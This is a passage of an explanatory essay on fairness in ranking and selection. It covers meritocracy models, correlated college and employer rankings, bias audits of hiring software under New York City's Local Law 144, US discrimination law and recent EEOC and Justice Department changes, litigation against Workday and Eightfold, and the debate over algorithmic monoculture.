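All these rules apply to one selection at a time. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (Pokharel, Sen and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) models a college that selects on merit in every generation. Two identical groups each contain high and low achievers. The college takes high achievers first and treats the groups alike, so equally able people have equal chances. Most of its students become high achievers, whatever they were before. Rejected high achievers usually become low achievers, and rejected low achievers remain low achievers. The next generation inherits the result, and the college selects again.

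Chance alone creates gaps between the groups, but these gaps eventually close. If the college has room for 30 percent of the population and turns 90 percent of its students into high achievers, both groups tend toward 27 percent high achievers. The gaps can be large in small populations with few places, and they last longer when the college does more for its students.

Pokharel and colleagues then make one change. Whichever group has more high achievers gets a small advantage for its rejected members, perhaps because they know more people who can help them find work. The group that happens to get ahead now stays ahead permanently. If the advantage is large enough, the other group ends up with no high achievers at all. The threshold is:

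2 × capacity × (1 − success rate) / (1 − 2 × capacity)

When places are scarce, one group can shut out the other much more easily. With room for 30 percent of the population and a success rate of 90 percent, rejected members of the leading group would need an extra 15 percentage points in their chance of becoming high achievers for this to happen. With room for only 10 percent, 2.5 points would be enough.

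The model is deliberately simple, and its harshest result depends on the assumption that rejected low achievers in the trailing group have no chance of rising. But the researchers also ran a simulation in which ability varied continuously and children differed from their parents at random. With a small advantage, the leading group still got about 60 percent of the places in the long run, and with larger advantages it got more than 70 percent. Adding places reduced the gap but did not eliminate it.

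Lydia Liu and others showed in a 2018 study, cited by Pokharel and colleagues, that enforcing a fairness measure can leave a disadvantaged group worse off over time. In lending, for example, people who get loans they can't repay end up with worse credit records.

### Fair rankings and unfair matches

Several fair rankings can also produce an unfair result together. Suppose two colleges each accept the top 20 percent of the same applicants, and each college's ranking contains two groups in equal proportions at every level. In the first group, an applicant's score at one college is unrelated to her score at the other. In the second, each applicant gets the same score at both. Members of the first group have two separate chances, so 36 percent of them get at least one offer (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). Only 20 percent of the second group do, because the second college rejects everyone in that group whom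 the first rejects.

An auditor who looked at either college alone would find nothing wrong. *Correlation of rankings in matching markets* (Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski, 2022) proves a general version of this for colleges with limited places. If each college scores two groups equally well overall, members of the group whose scores agree more closely between colleges are more likely to get no place, though both groups have equal chances of getting into their first choice. The proof requires that cutoffs fall as colleges' scores agree more closely, which always happens with two colleges but not necessarily with more.

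Scores can agree more closely for one group than for another for ordinary reasons. An applicant who submits an SAT score gives every college the same number, but if the applicant withholds it, each college judges the rest of the file in its own way. In Chile's school system, children usually have priority at a sibling's school, which gives them a chance that doesn't depend on how other schools rank them. In 2023, 21.3 percent of disadvantaged pupils had this priority, compared with 15.6 percent of others. Software used by several employers can have a similar effect if it judges one group more uniformly than another.

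Castera and colleagues show that when colleges' scores for one group of applicants become more similar, more applicants in every group get their first choice. This is because the colleges then make more of their offers to the same people, each of whom can accept only one, so they have to lower their cutoffs to fill their places. A regulator who made the scores less alike to help one group would therefore reduce the total number of applicants who get their first choice.

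### What American law allows

American employers and colleges can't legally apply many of these corrections to race. In the 1980s, the federal employment service compared job seekers' scores on an aptitude test only with those of people of the same race, a practice called race-norming. In 1989, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences supported adjusting the scores because the test's errors excluded a larger share of able minority workers than of able white workers, which is an argument for equal error rates. Congress banned the practice in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which forbids employers to adjust scores, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter the results of employment tests on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin.

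An employer therefore can't use separate cutoffs to equalize selection rates between racial groups, or use FA\*IR to reorder test results by race or sex. It is less clear whether a résumé score from hiring software counts as an employment test, but either way, moving applicants up or down because of their race would risk breaking the general ban on racial discrimination in hiring.

Throwing out the results can be illegal too. New Haven discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than minority candidates. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that this discriminated against those who had earned promotion, because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for discrimination against minority candidates.

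Colleges used to have more freedom. In 1978 the Supreme Court banned racial quotas in admissions but let colleges count race as one factor among many. It ended that practice in 2023, when it ruled against Harvard and the University of North Carolina. An applicant may still write about how race has affected her life, and a college may credit her for the courage or determination this shows, but not for her race itself.

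The Rooney Rule doesn't change anyone's score, but it can still cause legal trouble. In July 2025, the Justice Department issued guidance to organizations that receive federal money. Its examples of unlawful practices included requiring a minimum number of interviewees from particular racial groups.

Selectors have more freedom when they define groups by something other than race. The imaginary college could favor applicants from poorly funded schools, and some states guarantee university places to the top students of every high school. Opponents argue that choosing a race-neutral rule because of its racial effect is also discrimination. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in a case about Thomas Jefferson High School, a selective public school in Virginia, and in 2024 the Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

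A selector can also look for a single formula that treats everyone alike and produces a more balanced result. *Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection* (Cai, 2026) recommends this partly because separate criteria for different groups carry legal risks. In its example, an admissions officer gives school grades and SAT scores equal weight and picks 500 students, of whom 150 are women and 30 are Black. The officer wants at least 200 women and 50 Black students, and will let each weight vary between 45 and 55 percent. An algorithm searches that range for the formula closest to the original that meets both targets, and might find one that gives grades 54 percent and SAT scores 46 percent.

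The formula doesn't use applicants' race or sex, but the officer still chose the weights for their effect on race and sex, so a court might not treat them as neutral. There may also be no formula in the range that meets all the targets. The officer then has to decide whether grades could reasonably count for 60 percent, or give up one of the targets.

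## Audits of hiring tools and the laws behind them

Employers who can't adjust test results by race or sex can still check how their software treats each group. The usual check is a bias audit, which compares groups' selection rates. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a company, and its software recommends 20 of the men and 12 of the women for interviews. The selection rates are 20 and 12 percent, so the women's impact ratio, which is their rate divided by the men's, is 0.6.

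American auditors usually compare this figure with the four-fifths rule, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. To pass here, the software would have had to recommend at least 16 women. Four federal agencies adopted the rule in 1978 in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. It is only a rule of thumb, so a low ratio is a reason to investigate the software, not proof that it discriminates.

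### What the impact ratio misses

With so few applicants, the gap could easily be luck. If the software gave all 200 people the same 16 percent chance, the numbers of men and women it recommended would still differ by eight or more about one time in seven, and it would fail the four-fifths rule almost half the time. With many applicants, software can pass the rule despite a gap that chance would almost never produce. For example, if it recommends 2,000 of 10,000 men and 1,700 of 10,000 women, it passes with a ratio of 0.85. Auditors therefore need a test of statistical significance as well as the ratio.

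An audit that combines several jobs can also find a gap that doesn't exist in any of them. Suppose the 200 people applied for two different jobs.

| Job | Men recommended | Women recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 15 of 50 | 3 of 10 | 1.0 |
| Office | 5 of 50 | 9 of 90 | 1.0 |
| Both | 20 of 100 | 12 of 100 | 0.6 |

Pooling data from different jobs can show a gap between men and women even when they have the same chance in each job, if most of the women apply for the job that is harder to get. Pooling can also hide a gap if the software favors men for one job and women for another. New York City, which requires bias audits, lets several employers pool their data in one audit, which makes both mistakes more likely.

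The auditor also has to know which applicants are men and which are women, and many leave that question blank. Suppose another 50 women left it blank, and the software recommended 18 of them. The real rate for women would be 30 out of 150, the same as the men's.

People who never applied don't appear in the data. Suppose the company starts advertising for ten years of unbroken experience, and 40 of the 100 women decide not to apply. If the software still recommends the same 12, the women's selection rate rises from 12% to 20% and the ratio rises to 1, although no woman is better off.

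Finally, the ratio doesn't show whether the software chooses people well. Software that picked applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1 in a large pool, but it would be useless to the employer and unfair to the best applicants. To find out whether a score predicts performance, an employer needs a validation study. The 1978 guidelines recognize three kinds. For a payroll job, the employer could check whether people with high scores later make fewer mistakes, show that the test consists of real payroll tasks, or show that it measures a trait the work requires, such as attention to detail. Checking later mistakes gives the most direct evidence, but only for the people the employer hired.

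### New York City's median test

New York City was the first government to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" must hire an independent auditor every year, publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. The audit covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, but not age or disability.

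Software that only gives people scores has no selection rate until the employer decides how far down the list to go. The city's rules get around this by treating everyone above the median, the middle score of all the applicants, as if the software had selected them:

impact ratio = share of the group scoring above the median / same share in the group where it is highest

This works badly for employers who want only the best few. Suppose software scores 100 men and 100 women as follows.

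| Score | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 90 to 100 | 20 | 0 |
| 60 to 89 | 30 | 50 |
| Below 60 | 50 | 50 |

Half of each group scores above the median, so the ratio is 1. But the top tenth of the applicants, 20 people, are all men. An employer who interviews only those 20 will interview no women, even though the published audit will show no disparity.

The problem also occurs with less unusual scores. *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two bell curves that have the same average, 50, but different spreads. If the standard deviations are 6 and 14, the median test gives a ratio of 1. But when an employer takes the top tenth of all applicants, it selects about 18 percent of the group with the wider spread and less than 2 percent of the other. For the imaginary college's two groups of applicants, whose averages differ by six marks, the ratio would be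 0.67 on the median test but 0.37 at the college's actual cutoff.

Filippi and colleagues, who work for the auditing company Holistic AI, also found the problem in real data. A recruitment company had trained ten models to score candidates from 0 to 100 and passed everyone above 50. The researchers compared the median test with this real cutoff for 77,460 candidates, checking sex and ethnicity separately for each model. In four of the 20 comparisons, the model met the four-fifths rule under one method but not the other. In three of these, it met the rule under the median test but failed it at the real cutoff.

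Filippi and colleagues suggest averaging the impact ratio over every cutoff, or calculating the share of cutoffs at which it is at least 0.8. Both measures would detect the all-male top tenth more reliably than the median test, but they also include cutoffs that no employer would use. A company that interviews five of 250 applicants mostly needs to know the ratio near the top 2 percent. Filippi and colleagues accept that the measures improve if the auditor knows roughly what share of candidates the employer will reject.

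### How many employers comply

The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies using the same software can therefore have different duties, and each company judges for itself whether the law applies.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. The study could not establish whether the other employers had broken the law, because some may not use automated hiring tools and others may have decided that their use falls outside the law's definition. The paper calls this uncertainty "null compliance."

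Some employers may also have done an audit and kept it private. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day, or about $547,500 a year, but a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and publishing a low ratio could lead to one. This may be why nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied with it, although the employer may have broken other laws.

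The city relies mainly on complaints to enforce the law, and applicants seldom know enough to complain. City officials reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, but an audit published by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025 found 17 potential violations among the same companies. These findings suggest that the law's definitions did require some of the missing audits and notices.

### Three tests for three legal questions

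Whether a low ratio is unlawful depends largely on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans job discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled on a company that required workers to have a high school education or pass an intelligence test. Neither requirement was closely related to doing the jobs well, and both excluded Black workers disproportionately. The Court held that Title VII prohibited them whether or not the company meant to discriminate. Under this theory, called disparate impact, a neutral practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately excludes a protected group without adequate justification.

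Congress added the theory to the statute in 1991. A case that reaches trial now has three steps, which the Justice Department describes in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion that otherwise attacks the theory:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and "consistent with business necessity."
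3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refused to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

An audit of outcomes helps with the first step, a validation study helps with the second, and the third calls for a search for a less discriminatory alternative. Name-swapping tests, such as those researchers run on language models, mainly provide evidence for a different claim, that the software treats people differently because of their race or sex. They don't require demographic data, and an employer can run one before the software ranks any applicants. Because they compare each résumé with a copy of itself, they can also detect small effects.

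Suppose the software that recommended 20 men and 12 women lowers the score of anyone with a gap in employment. A name-swapping test can't detect this, and an outcome audit shows the ratio of 0.6 but not its cause. If the developer then removes the penalty and scores everyone again, the software might recommend 17 men and 15 women, a ratio of 0.88, without adjusting anyone's score for sex.

The employer would still need evidence that the new group can do the job as well as the old one, and nobody has seen how the newly recommended women perform at work. The comparison also depends on what the alternative replaces. In Li and colleagues' study, the exploration-based algorithm had a somewhat lower success rate than the standard one, so a company that already used the standard algorithm could argue that the alternative was less effective. But the company in the study used human recruiters, and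 the exploration-based algorithm had a higher success rate than they did and selected a more diverse group.

### The case against Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a company that sells hiring software is liable for what the software does. Derek Mobley says that employers using Workday rejected him for more than 100 jobs, and he alleges that its software has a disparate impact by race, age and disability. Workday did not employ him or turn him down, so he argues that it acted as the employers' "agent," according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). In July 2024, a federal court in California let him proceed on that theory.

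In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley to notify other older applicants so that they could join a collective claim under the federal age discrimination law. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* explains that the standard for this was low, and that Mobley met it by alleging that Workday had a single policy of using AI to "score, sort, rank, or screen" applicants. More than 15,000 people have joined.

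The judge's order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* describes a tool, Candidate Skills Match, that extracts skills from the job posting and the application, then gives the employer a label such as "strong," "good," "fair" or "low." Mobley alleges that a second tool learns which kinds of candidates an employer disfavors and recommends fewer of them. The court has not found this to be true, but if it is, the software copies employers' prejudices, as Amazon's abandoned tool did.

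Workday lost two more rulings in the summer of 2026. In June, the judge refused to dismiss claims under California law, because Workday has its headquarters in the state (Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*). In July, she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. These decisions only settle which claims can go forward, and none of them found that the software discriminated against anyone.

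The applicants now want to sue as nationwide classes, with claims about race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the two filings Workday made in response on November 10. Workday says the classes would include millions of people who applied to hundreds of employers over six years. It argues that two different companies built the three features at issue, that each employer decides whether to switch them on, and that recruiters make the decisions. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000 people in the age claim.

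Workday adds that applicants described the same results, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and at nearly 500 that had not. This weakens their accounts as evidence that the software caused the rejections. But it doesn't show that the software treated people fairly, because the accounts come from people who didn't get the jobs. To compare selection rates, an auditor would need results for all applicants, including the successful ones.

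According to Bot Mutiny, Workday also says the applicants' expert did not analyze age because the data the applicants obtained for the case don't include it. So in what may be the most important test of hiring software so far, neither side may be able to calculate the impact ratio for the age claim from those data.

Judge Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If Workday wins, the people in the age claim would have to sue individually (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). Few rejected applicants could afford a statistical study of software used by hundreds of employers. But if the employers used the software in very different ways, a single trial would be much like pooling the warehouse and office jobs, and could give the wrong answer for many of them.

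### Treating a score like a credit report

Two job applicants sued Eightfold, another maker of hiring software, in California in January 2026. They allege that Eightfold collects information about applicants and gives employers a score from 0 to 5 for how well each person is likely to suit the job. They argue that this makes the result a "consumer report" under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law that covers background checks for jobs as well as credit records. This claim doesn't depend on comparing groups.

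If a court agreed, an employer would have to tell applicants about the report and get their written permission. Before rejecting someone because of it, the employer would have to give that person a copy. Eightfold would have to let people see their files and dispute mistakes. The bookkeeper whose three years of self-employment disappeared when software read her résumé could then find the error and try to correct it before the employer rejected her.

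The law applies to companies that assemble information about people to supply reports to others, so the case depends partly on where Eightfold gets its data. The applicants allege that it gathers information from outside their applications. Eightfold says it uses only what candidates choose to share or what its customers provide, which would make it look more like an ordinary software supplier.

Even if the applicants win, these rights would mainly help people whose information is wrong. An applicant can't dispute a career gap that is recorded accurately, however much weight the software gives it. But applicants of any race, sex or age could use the rights without having to prove a difference between groups.

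### The government's case against disparate impact

The federal government used to support claims like Mobley's. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, backed him when Workday moved to dismiss his case, and Workday mostly lost that motion in July 2024. In 2025 an executive order from President Trump led the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in enforcement. The EEOC also removed 2023 guidance encouraging employers to test AI tools for unequal effects, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). In December 2025, the Justice Department dropped disparate impact from its rules for organizations that receive federal money, including schools (National Law Review's *Justice Department Erases Disparate Impact Liability from Title VI Enforcement Regulations* (2025)).

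On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises federal agencies on the law, went further and concluded that the EEOC's reading of disparate impact was unconstitutional. The office argues that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than others, so employers who fear lawsuits over unequal results will start choosing people by race to avoid them. New Haven did something like this when it threw out its firefighter exam. The office reasons that since the government can't discriminate by race, it can't pressure employers to do so either.

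The Office of Legal Counsel would keep disparate impact only as a way to uncover discrimination that is probably intentional, and would change all three steps of a case. At the first step, applicants would have to prove that the specific practice caused the gap, rather than something else in or outside the hiring process. At the second step, courts would presume that tests and school requirements are related to the job, and an employer would only have to show that a practice rationally serves a valid purpose. At the third step, an alternative practice would have to work as well and cost no more, and the employer would win if it was reasonably debatable whether the alternative met that standard.

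The opinion also objects to the cost of validation studies. The 1978 guidelines require employers to document 34 "essential" items for a study comparing scores with performance at work, 19 for one based on the job's content and 25 for one based on a trait. The objection is fair for small companies. But anyone judging whether a score works would need some of these items, such as a description of how the employer measured performance.

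Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarizes a reply that a group of former EEOC leaders published on July 1. They point out that since 1964 Title VII has also prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, which they say covers more than bad motives. They argue that the opinion relies too much on Justice Antonin Scalia's solo concurrence in the New Haven case and on a 2026 ruling about electoral districts. They also say the opinion gives no evidence that the law pressures employers to hire by race.

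The critics have the better argument on the history. The Supreme Court said in *Griggs* that the absence of discriminatory intent did not make the company's requirements lawful, and Congress later put disparate impact into the statute. The Office of Legal Counsel answers that the facts of *Griggs* at least suggested intent, because Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. The New Haven case shows that an employer can come under pressure to hire by race, but one city is weak evidence about employers in general.

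The presumption that selection methods are job-related would matter a great deal for software. That presumption is reasonable for a payroll test used to fill a payroll job, but harder to justify for a score that a model built from thousands of details in old résumés, and the employer may not know which details the model uses. The former EEOC leaders warn that the opinion would let employers use AI tools without validating them. Applicants, who usually can't see the software, would have to identify the practice that hurt them and find an equally good alternative.

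Supporters of the opinion think it brings employers closer to judging people on merit. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) quotes the Center for Equal Opportunity, a conservative group, which welcomed the opinion as clearing the way for "a true meritocracy." That would be true if the tests measured ability to do the job, but the opinion would make it easier for employers to use tests without checking whether they measure this.

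### Fewer guidelines and less data

In December 2026, the EEOC approved a final rule rescinding the 1978 guidelines, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). Before the vote, the National Law Review reported that the agency planned for the change to take effect in January 2027 and said it would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. At least one of those agencies, the federal government's personnel office (OPM), had already removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations in July. The four-fifths rule therefore loses its most important official backing, although auditors and courts can still use it.

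On December 8, the EEOC also voted 2–1 to stop requiring large companies to report the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers each year. The requirement dated from 1966 and applied to tens of thousands of companies, according to the Associated Press' *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026). The reports counted employees in each job category, not applicants, so nobody could calculate a hiring tool's impact ratio from them. Investigators used them to decide which employers to examine more closely.

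NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) reports that the agency's chair, Andrea Lucas, said companies had misused the data to hire and promote people by race and sex, and that some had paid managers bonuses for meeting diversity targets. She added that the EEOC can still subpoena such data during an investigation. Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democrat on the commission, replied, "Erasing data won't erase discrimination. It will make it harder to prove." A subpoena is useful once investigators suspect a particular employer, but they will have less information for identifying which employers to suspect.

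### What still applies in the states and Europe

Title VII itself has not changed. Husch Blackwell explains that the Justice Department's opinion doesn't bind the courts or override the Supreme Court, and that applicants can still bring their own suits against employers. The opinion also expressly excludes age discrimination, so its reasoning would not directly decide the age claim against Workday even if courts adopted it.

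Employers therefore still have reasons to audit their software. Stefanie Camfield, a lawyer who advises employers, told Bloomberg Government that courts are unlikely to hear many disputes over today's practices before Trump leaves office, and that the next administration might return to the old policy. But economists who do broad audits of companies' employment practices said they had seen fewer new clients in recent years. Employers also have an incentive not to audit, because an audit can create evidence against them, and Local Law 144 failed to overcome that incentive.

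State laws are moving in the other direction. Since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from defending against discrimination claims by blaming their AI software, according to Mills. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in hiring in ways that have a discriminatory effect, even if unintended, and has required them to tell applicants that they use it. California regulations from October 2025 require employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years and allow courts to consider whether an employer tested its system for bias. This gives California employers a reason to audit their systems, because a good audit can help them in court.

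The European Union's AI Act sets duties for developers before they sell the software. Its high-risk category includes systems that filter or evaluate job applicants, decide admission to schools and universities, or grade students. Developers of these systems will have to check their data for bias, document how the system works and design it so that a person can oversee it. Under strict conditions, they may use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect bias, which addresses one of the main obstacles to an audit. In most cases they can certify their own compliance, whereas New York City requires an independent auditor.

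Employers and schools will also have duties, such as telling people when they use a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. People will be able to ask for an explanation of such a decision if it significantly affects them. The EU had planned to apply these rules from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to December 2, 2027. Until then, job applicants and students in the EU have to rely on older discrimination and data protection laws.

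## The case that correcting a ranking does not correct the system

Fairness rules, audits and discrimination law mostly apply to one selection at a time. A critic can accept that a score is accurate, the software passes its audit and the employer has obeyed the law, and still think that schools, colleges and employers together treat people badly. Researchers can check the claims behind some arguments for this view, but other arguments depend on what people think they owe each other.

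### What a model's statistics leave out

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that fairness is a property of institutions such as employment and criminal justice, and that computer scientists are mistaken to treat it as a property of software, which is only one part of an institution. They use the term "framing trap" for measuring fairness without accounting for everyone who affects the outcome. For example, some courts use a tool that scores how risky it would be to release a defendant before trial. Its developer may guarantee that the racial gap will stay below a certain size if judges use particular cutoffs. But judges sometimes ignore the scores, and if they do so more often for one group, the actual gap may be larger.

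There is some evidence that correcting a ranking does not correct the system. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2025) cites Megan Stevenson's research on Kentucky, where risk scores helped white defendants more than Black ones. Within each county, the two groups benefited about equally. The gap arose because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas, which an audit of the scores would not have shown. People who use a ranking can also narrow a gap, as Jobindex's recruiters did by not simply contacting the top names on the software's list.

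Narayanan thinks bias audits of hiring software also test for the wrong thing. As far as he knows, no vendor has let independent auditors check whether its scores predict job performance. When journalists tested Retorio, a tool that analyzes video interviews, the same video scored much higher after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background or glasses to the candidate's face. A tool like that could still treat men and women equally. Narayanan also finds it demeaning to make people perform for a machine. He says employers mostly do this to applicants for low-paid jobs, such as those in shops and call centers, and rarely to the psychologists and engineers who build the tools. An audit that compares applicants for the same job can't detect this difference. He calls algorithmic fairness "a bandage for a bandage" because he thinks the software already distracts from the fact that companies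 don't know how to choose good employees.

Green's *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) applies a similar criticism to the conflict that Chouldechova and Kleinberg et al. proved between fairness measures. The conflict arises because groups differ before the selection, and it does so much harm because the result has such large consequences. Green therefore recommends reducing both the differences between groups and how much depends on the selection. For college admissions, this would mean narrowing the racial gap in schooling and creating more ways to live well without a degree. A perfectly accurate test would satisfy both conflicting measures, but colleges using it would still admit fewer people from the group with worse schools.

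The narrower work may still be useful. Selbst and colleagues call most of the works they criticize "excellent on their own terms." Narayanan accepts that public pressure over discrimination has led to real changes. Amazon dropped its résumé tool, and British police changed a risk tool after concerns that it flagged too many people from poor neighborhoods. He adds that it is hard to test whether small improvements delay bigger reforms. Unless they do, an employer has no reason to wait for school reform before fixing its software.

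A badly done audit can also miss disparities, for example by combining results from different positions. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used the vendor pymetrics. Applicants play online games designed to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each employer, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish how the employer's current employees play from how other people play. Overall, pymetrics recommended 52.5 percent of applications from Black people and 58.3 percent of those from white people, an impact ratio of 0.90. But when each position was analyzed separately, 10.6 percent of the 772 positions with enough data had a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants. The positions with these low ratios received about 26 percent of Black people's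 applications.

The company had tried to remove bias from each model before using it. The 1978 federal guidelines already called for analyzing each job separately, so an auditor could have found these gaps without any new theory of fairness.

### When every gate passes its audit

A series of selections can produce a large gap even if each one passes the four-fifths rule. Suppose a pupil has to get into an advanced course, then a college, then a job. At each stage, 50 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other get through, an impact ratio of 0.8. Out of 1,000 pupils in each group, 125 from the first group get the job but only 64 from the second. The overall ratio is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51.

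The multiplication is correct, but it doesn't show that having three gates caused the gap. If all three gates used marks from the same exam, the highest cutoff would decide who gets the job, and removing the other two gates would change nothing. At the imaginary college, the impact ratio at a cutoff of 71 marks is 37 percent whether or not applicants first had to score 56.

A later gate can undo the effect of an earlier one. Suppose two groups of 100 people are equally able, but a biased first gate admits the best 50 from one group and only the best 40 from the other. A second gate then accurately picks the best 30 from each group. The ten people the first gate wrongly excluded would have failed at the second anyway, so the groups end up equal. But an auditor who looked only at the second gate would see that it passed 30 of 50 people from the first group and 30 of 40 from the second, and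 might conclude that it was biased against the first group.

Disadvantages accumulate when each stage of selection adds a new obstacle, or when failing at one stage leaves people less prepared for the next. School tracking can leave pupils less prepared, since those in a lower mathematics course seldom catch up with the sequence that leads to calculus. To measure how much disadvantage accumulates, researchers would have to follow the same people from school into work, but a bias audit usually covers one tool or employer.

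Employers can at least check their own stages together. Under the 1978 guidelines, they were supposed to look first at the whole selection process for a job, so three stages at one company with ratios of 0.8 would have shown up as a combined ratio of 0.51. Nobody is responsible for checking a school, a college and an employer together in this way, and each can truthfully say that it met the standard.

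Whether an employer should make up for what happened at school is a question of values. A defender of ranking can say that employers owe applicants an accurate judgment of what they can do now, and that schools should answer for the rest. Green argues that judging everyone by their current abilities perpetuates earlier injustice. The effect on job performance also matters. An employer that lowers its standard for a job may hire people who do it less well, while one that pays for training may avoid this.

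### One score for many employers

In shared scoring, many gatekeepers use the same or closely correlated scores. Suppose an applicant has a 10 percent chance with each of ten employers. If they judge her independently, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent. If they all use the same score, a rejection by one means a rejection by all, and the chance is 90 percent. She gets one offer on average in either case, but with a shared score she gets either ten offers or none.

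The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that this difference matters morally. In their view, one employer's arbitrary decision usually does no serious wrong because the applicant can try elsewhere, but if many employers use the same arbitrary rule, she may have no other employer to try. They consider this unfair even when the system is accurate overall. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) describes shared scoring as a severe bottleneck, in Joseph Fishkin's sense.

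*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) predicted that if employers' systems share components, such as training data, more people will be rejected by every employer they apply to. Bommasani and colleagues found something like this at pymetrics. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10 percent got no recommendation. If every decision had been independent, with the average rejection rate of 41.8 percent, the figure would have been about 3 percent. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4 percent got no recommendation. One likely reason is that pymetrics lets people play its games only once every 330 days and reuses the results, so a bad performance can affect an applicant for most of a year.

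Applying to more positions would lower an applicant's risk of getting no recommendation. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics score a random sample of 939 applicants with 495 of its models, regardless of their earlier results, and every applicant passed at least 52. But people don't apply everywhere, and the researchers also simulated applications to positions that each person might plausibly have considered. Applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

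Bommasani and colleagues contrast these results with Kline and colleagues' experiment, in which applicants with invented résumés failed everywhere about as often as independent decisions would predict. This comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues made their applicants about equally appealing, so employers had few differences in ability to agree on. Real applicants differ much more, and ten human recruiters would probably all reject someone who couldn't do the job. The pymetrics data don't measure how able the applicants were, so nobody knows how many of those who failed everywhere deserved a second chance.

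When employers use different software, many applicants rejected by one can still get an interview with another, but some are rejected by all of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulates employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers, 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview if each employer ranked people at random, and 75 percent would get none if all used the same ranking. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, around 20 percent got none. Some of the agreement between models may be correct, because good models should agree about who is qualified.

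### Why a shared score doesn't reduce the number of jobs

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply that critics forget how many jobs there are. Suppose 1,000 people apply to the ten employers, and each employer has 100 jobs and makes offers to the top 100 people on a shared list. Those 100 people can take only one job each, so the employers will go further down the list to fill the other 900 jobs. If the number of jobs is fixed and employers fill them all, shared scoring changes who is left without a job but not how many people are.

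It is also unclear whether a shared ranking is more likely to exclude a whole group. If the ranking places everyone in the group at the bottom, none of them will get a job, whereas employers with their own rankings might have hired some of them. But with separate rankings, someone can come second on every employer's list and still get no job, if each employer has one opening and a different favorite. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that the answer depends on how the algorithms treat different groups, and that neither system is clearly safer.

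This is a good reply to the claim that shared scoring causes mass unemployment, but it doesn't fully answer Creel and Hellman. Shared scoring may leave the number of people out of work unchanged while the same mistake keeps hurting the same people. Hedden and Raghavan answer that any decent algorithm would update its rankings as people gain experience and credentials. They regard a system that judges people only on things they can't change as a caricature. The waiting period at pymetrics stops applicants from improving their results for 330 days, though it is less extreme than such a system.

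They also think that getting past the software is worth little to someone who doesn't get the job. They accept that an interview can provide practice and encouragement, and that some people will value being considered by a person for its own sake. How much this matters depends partly on one's values.

### How shared scoring affects the quality of hiring

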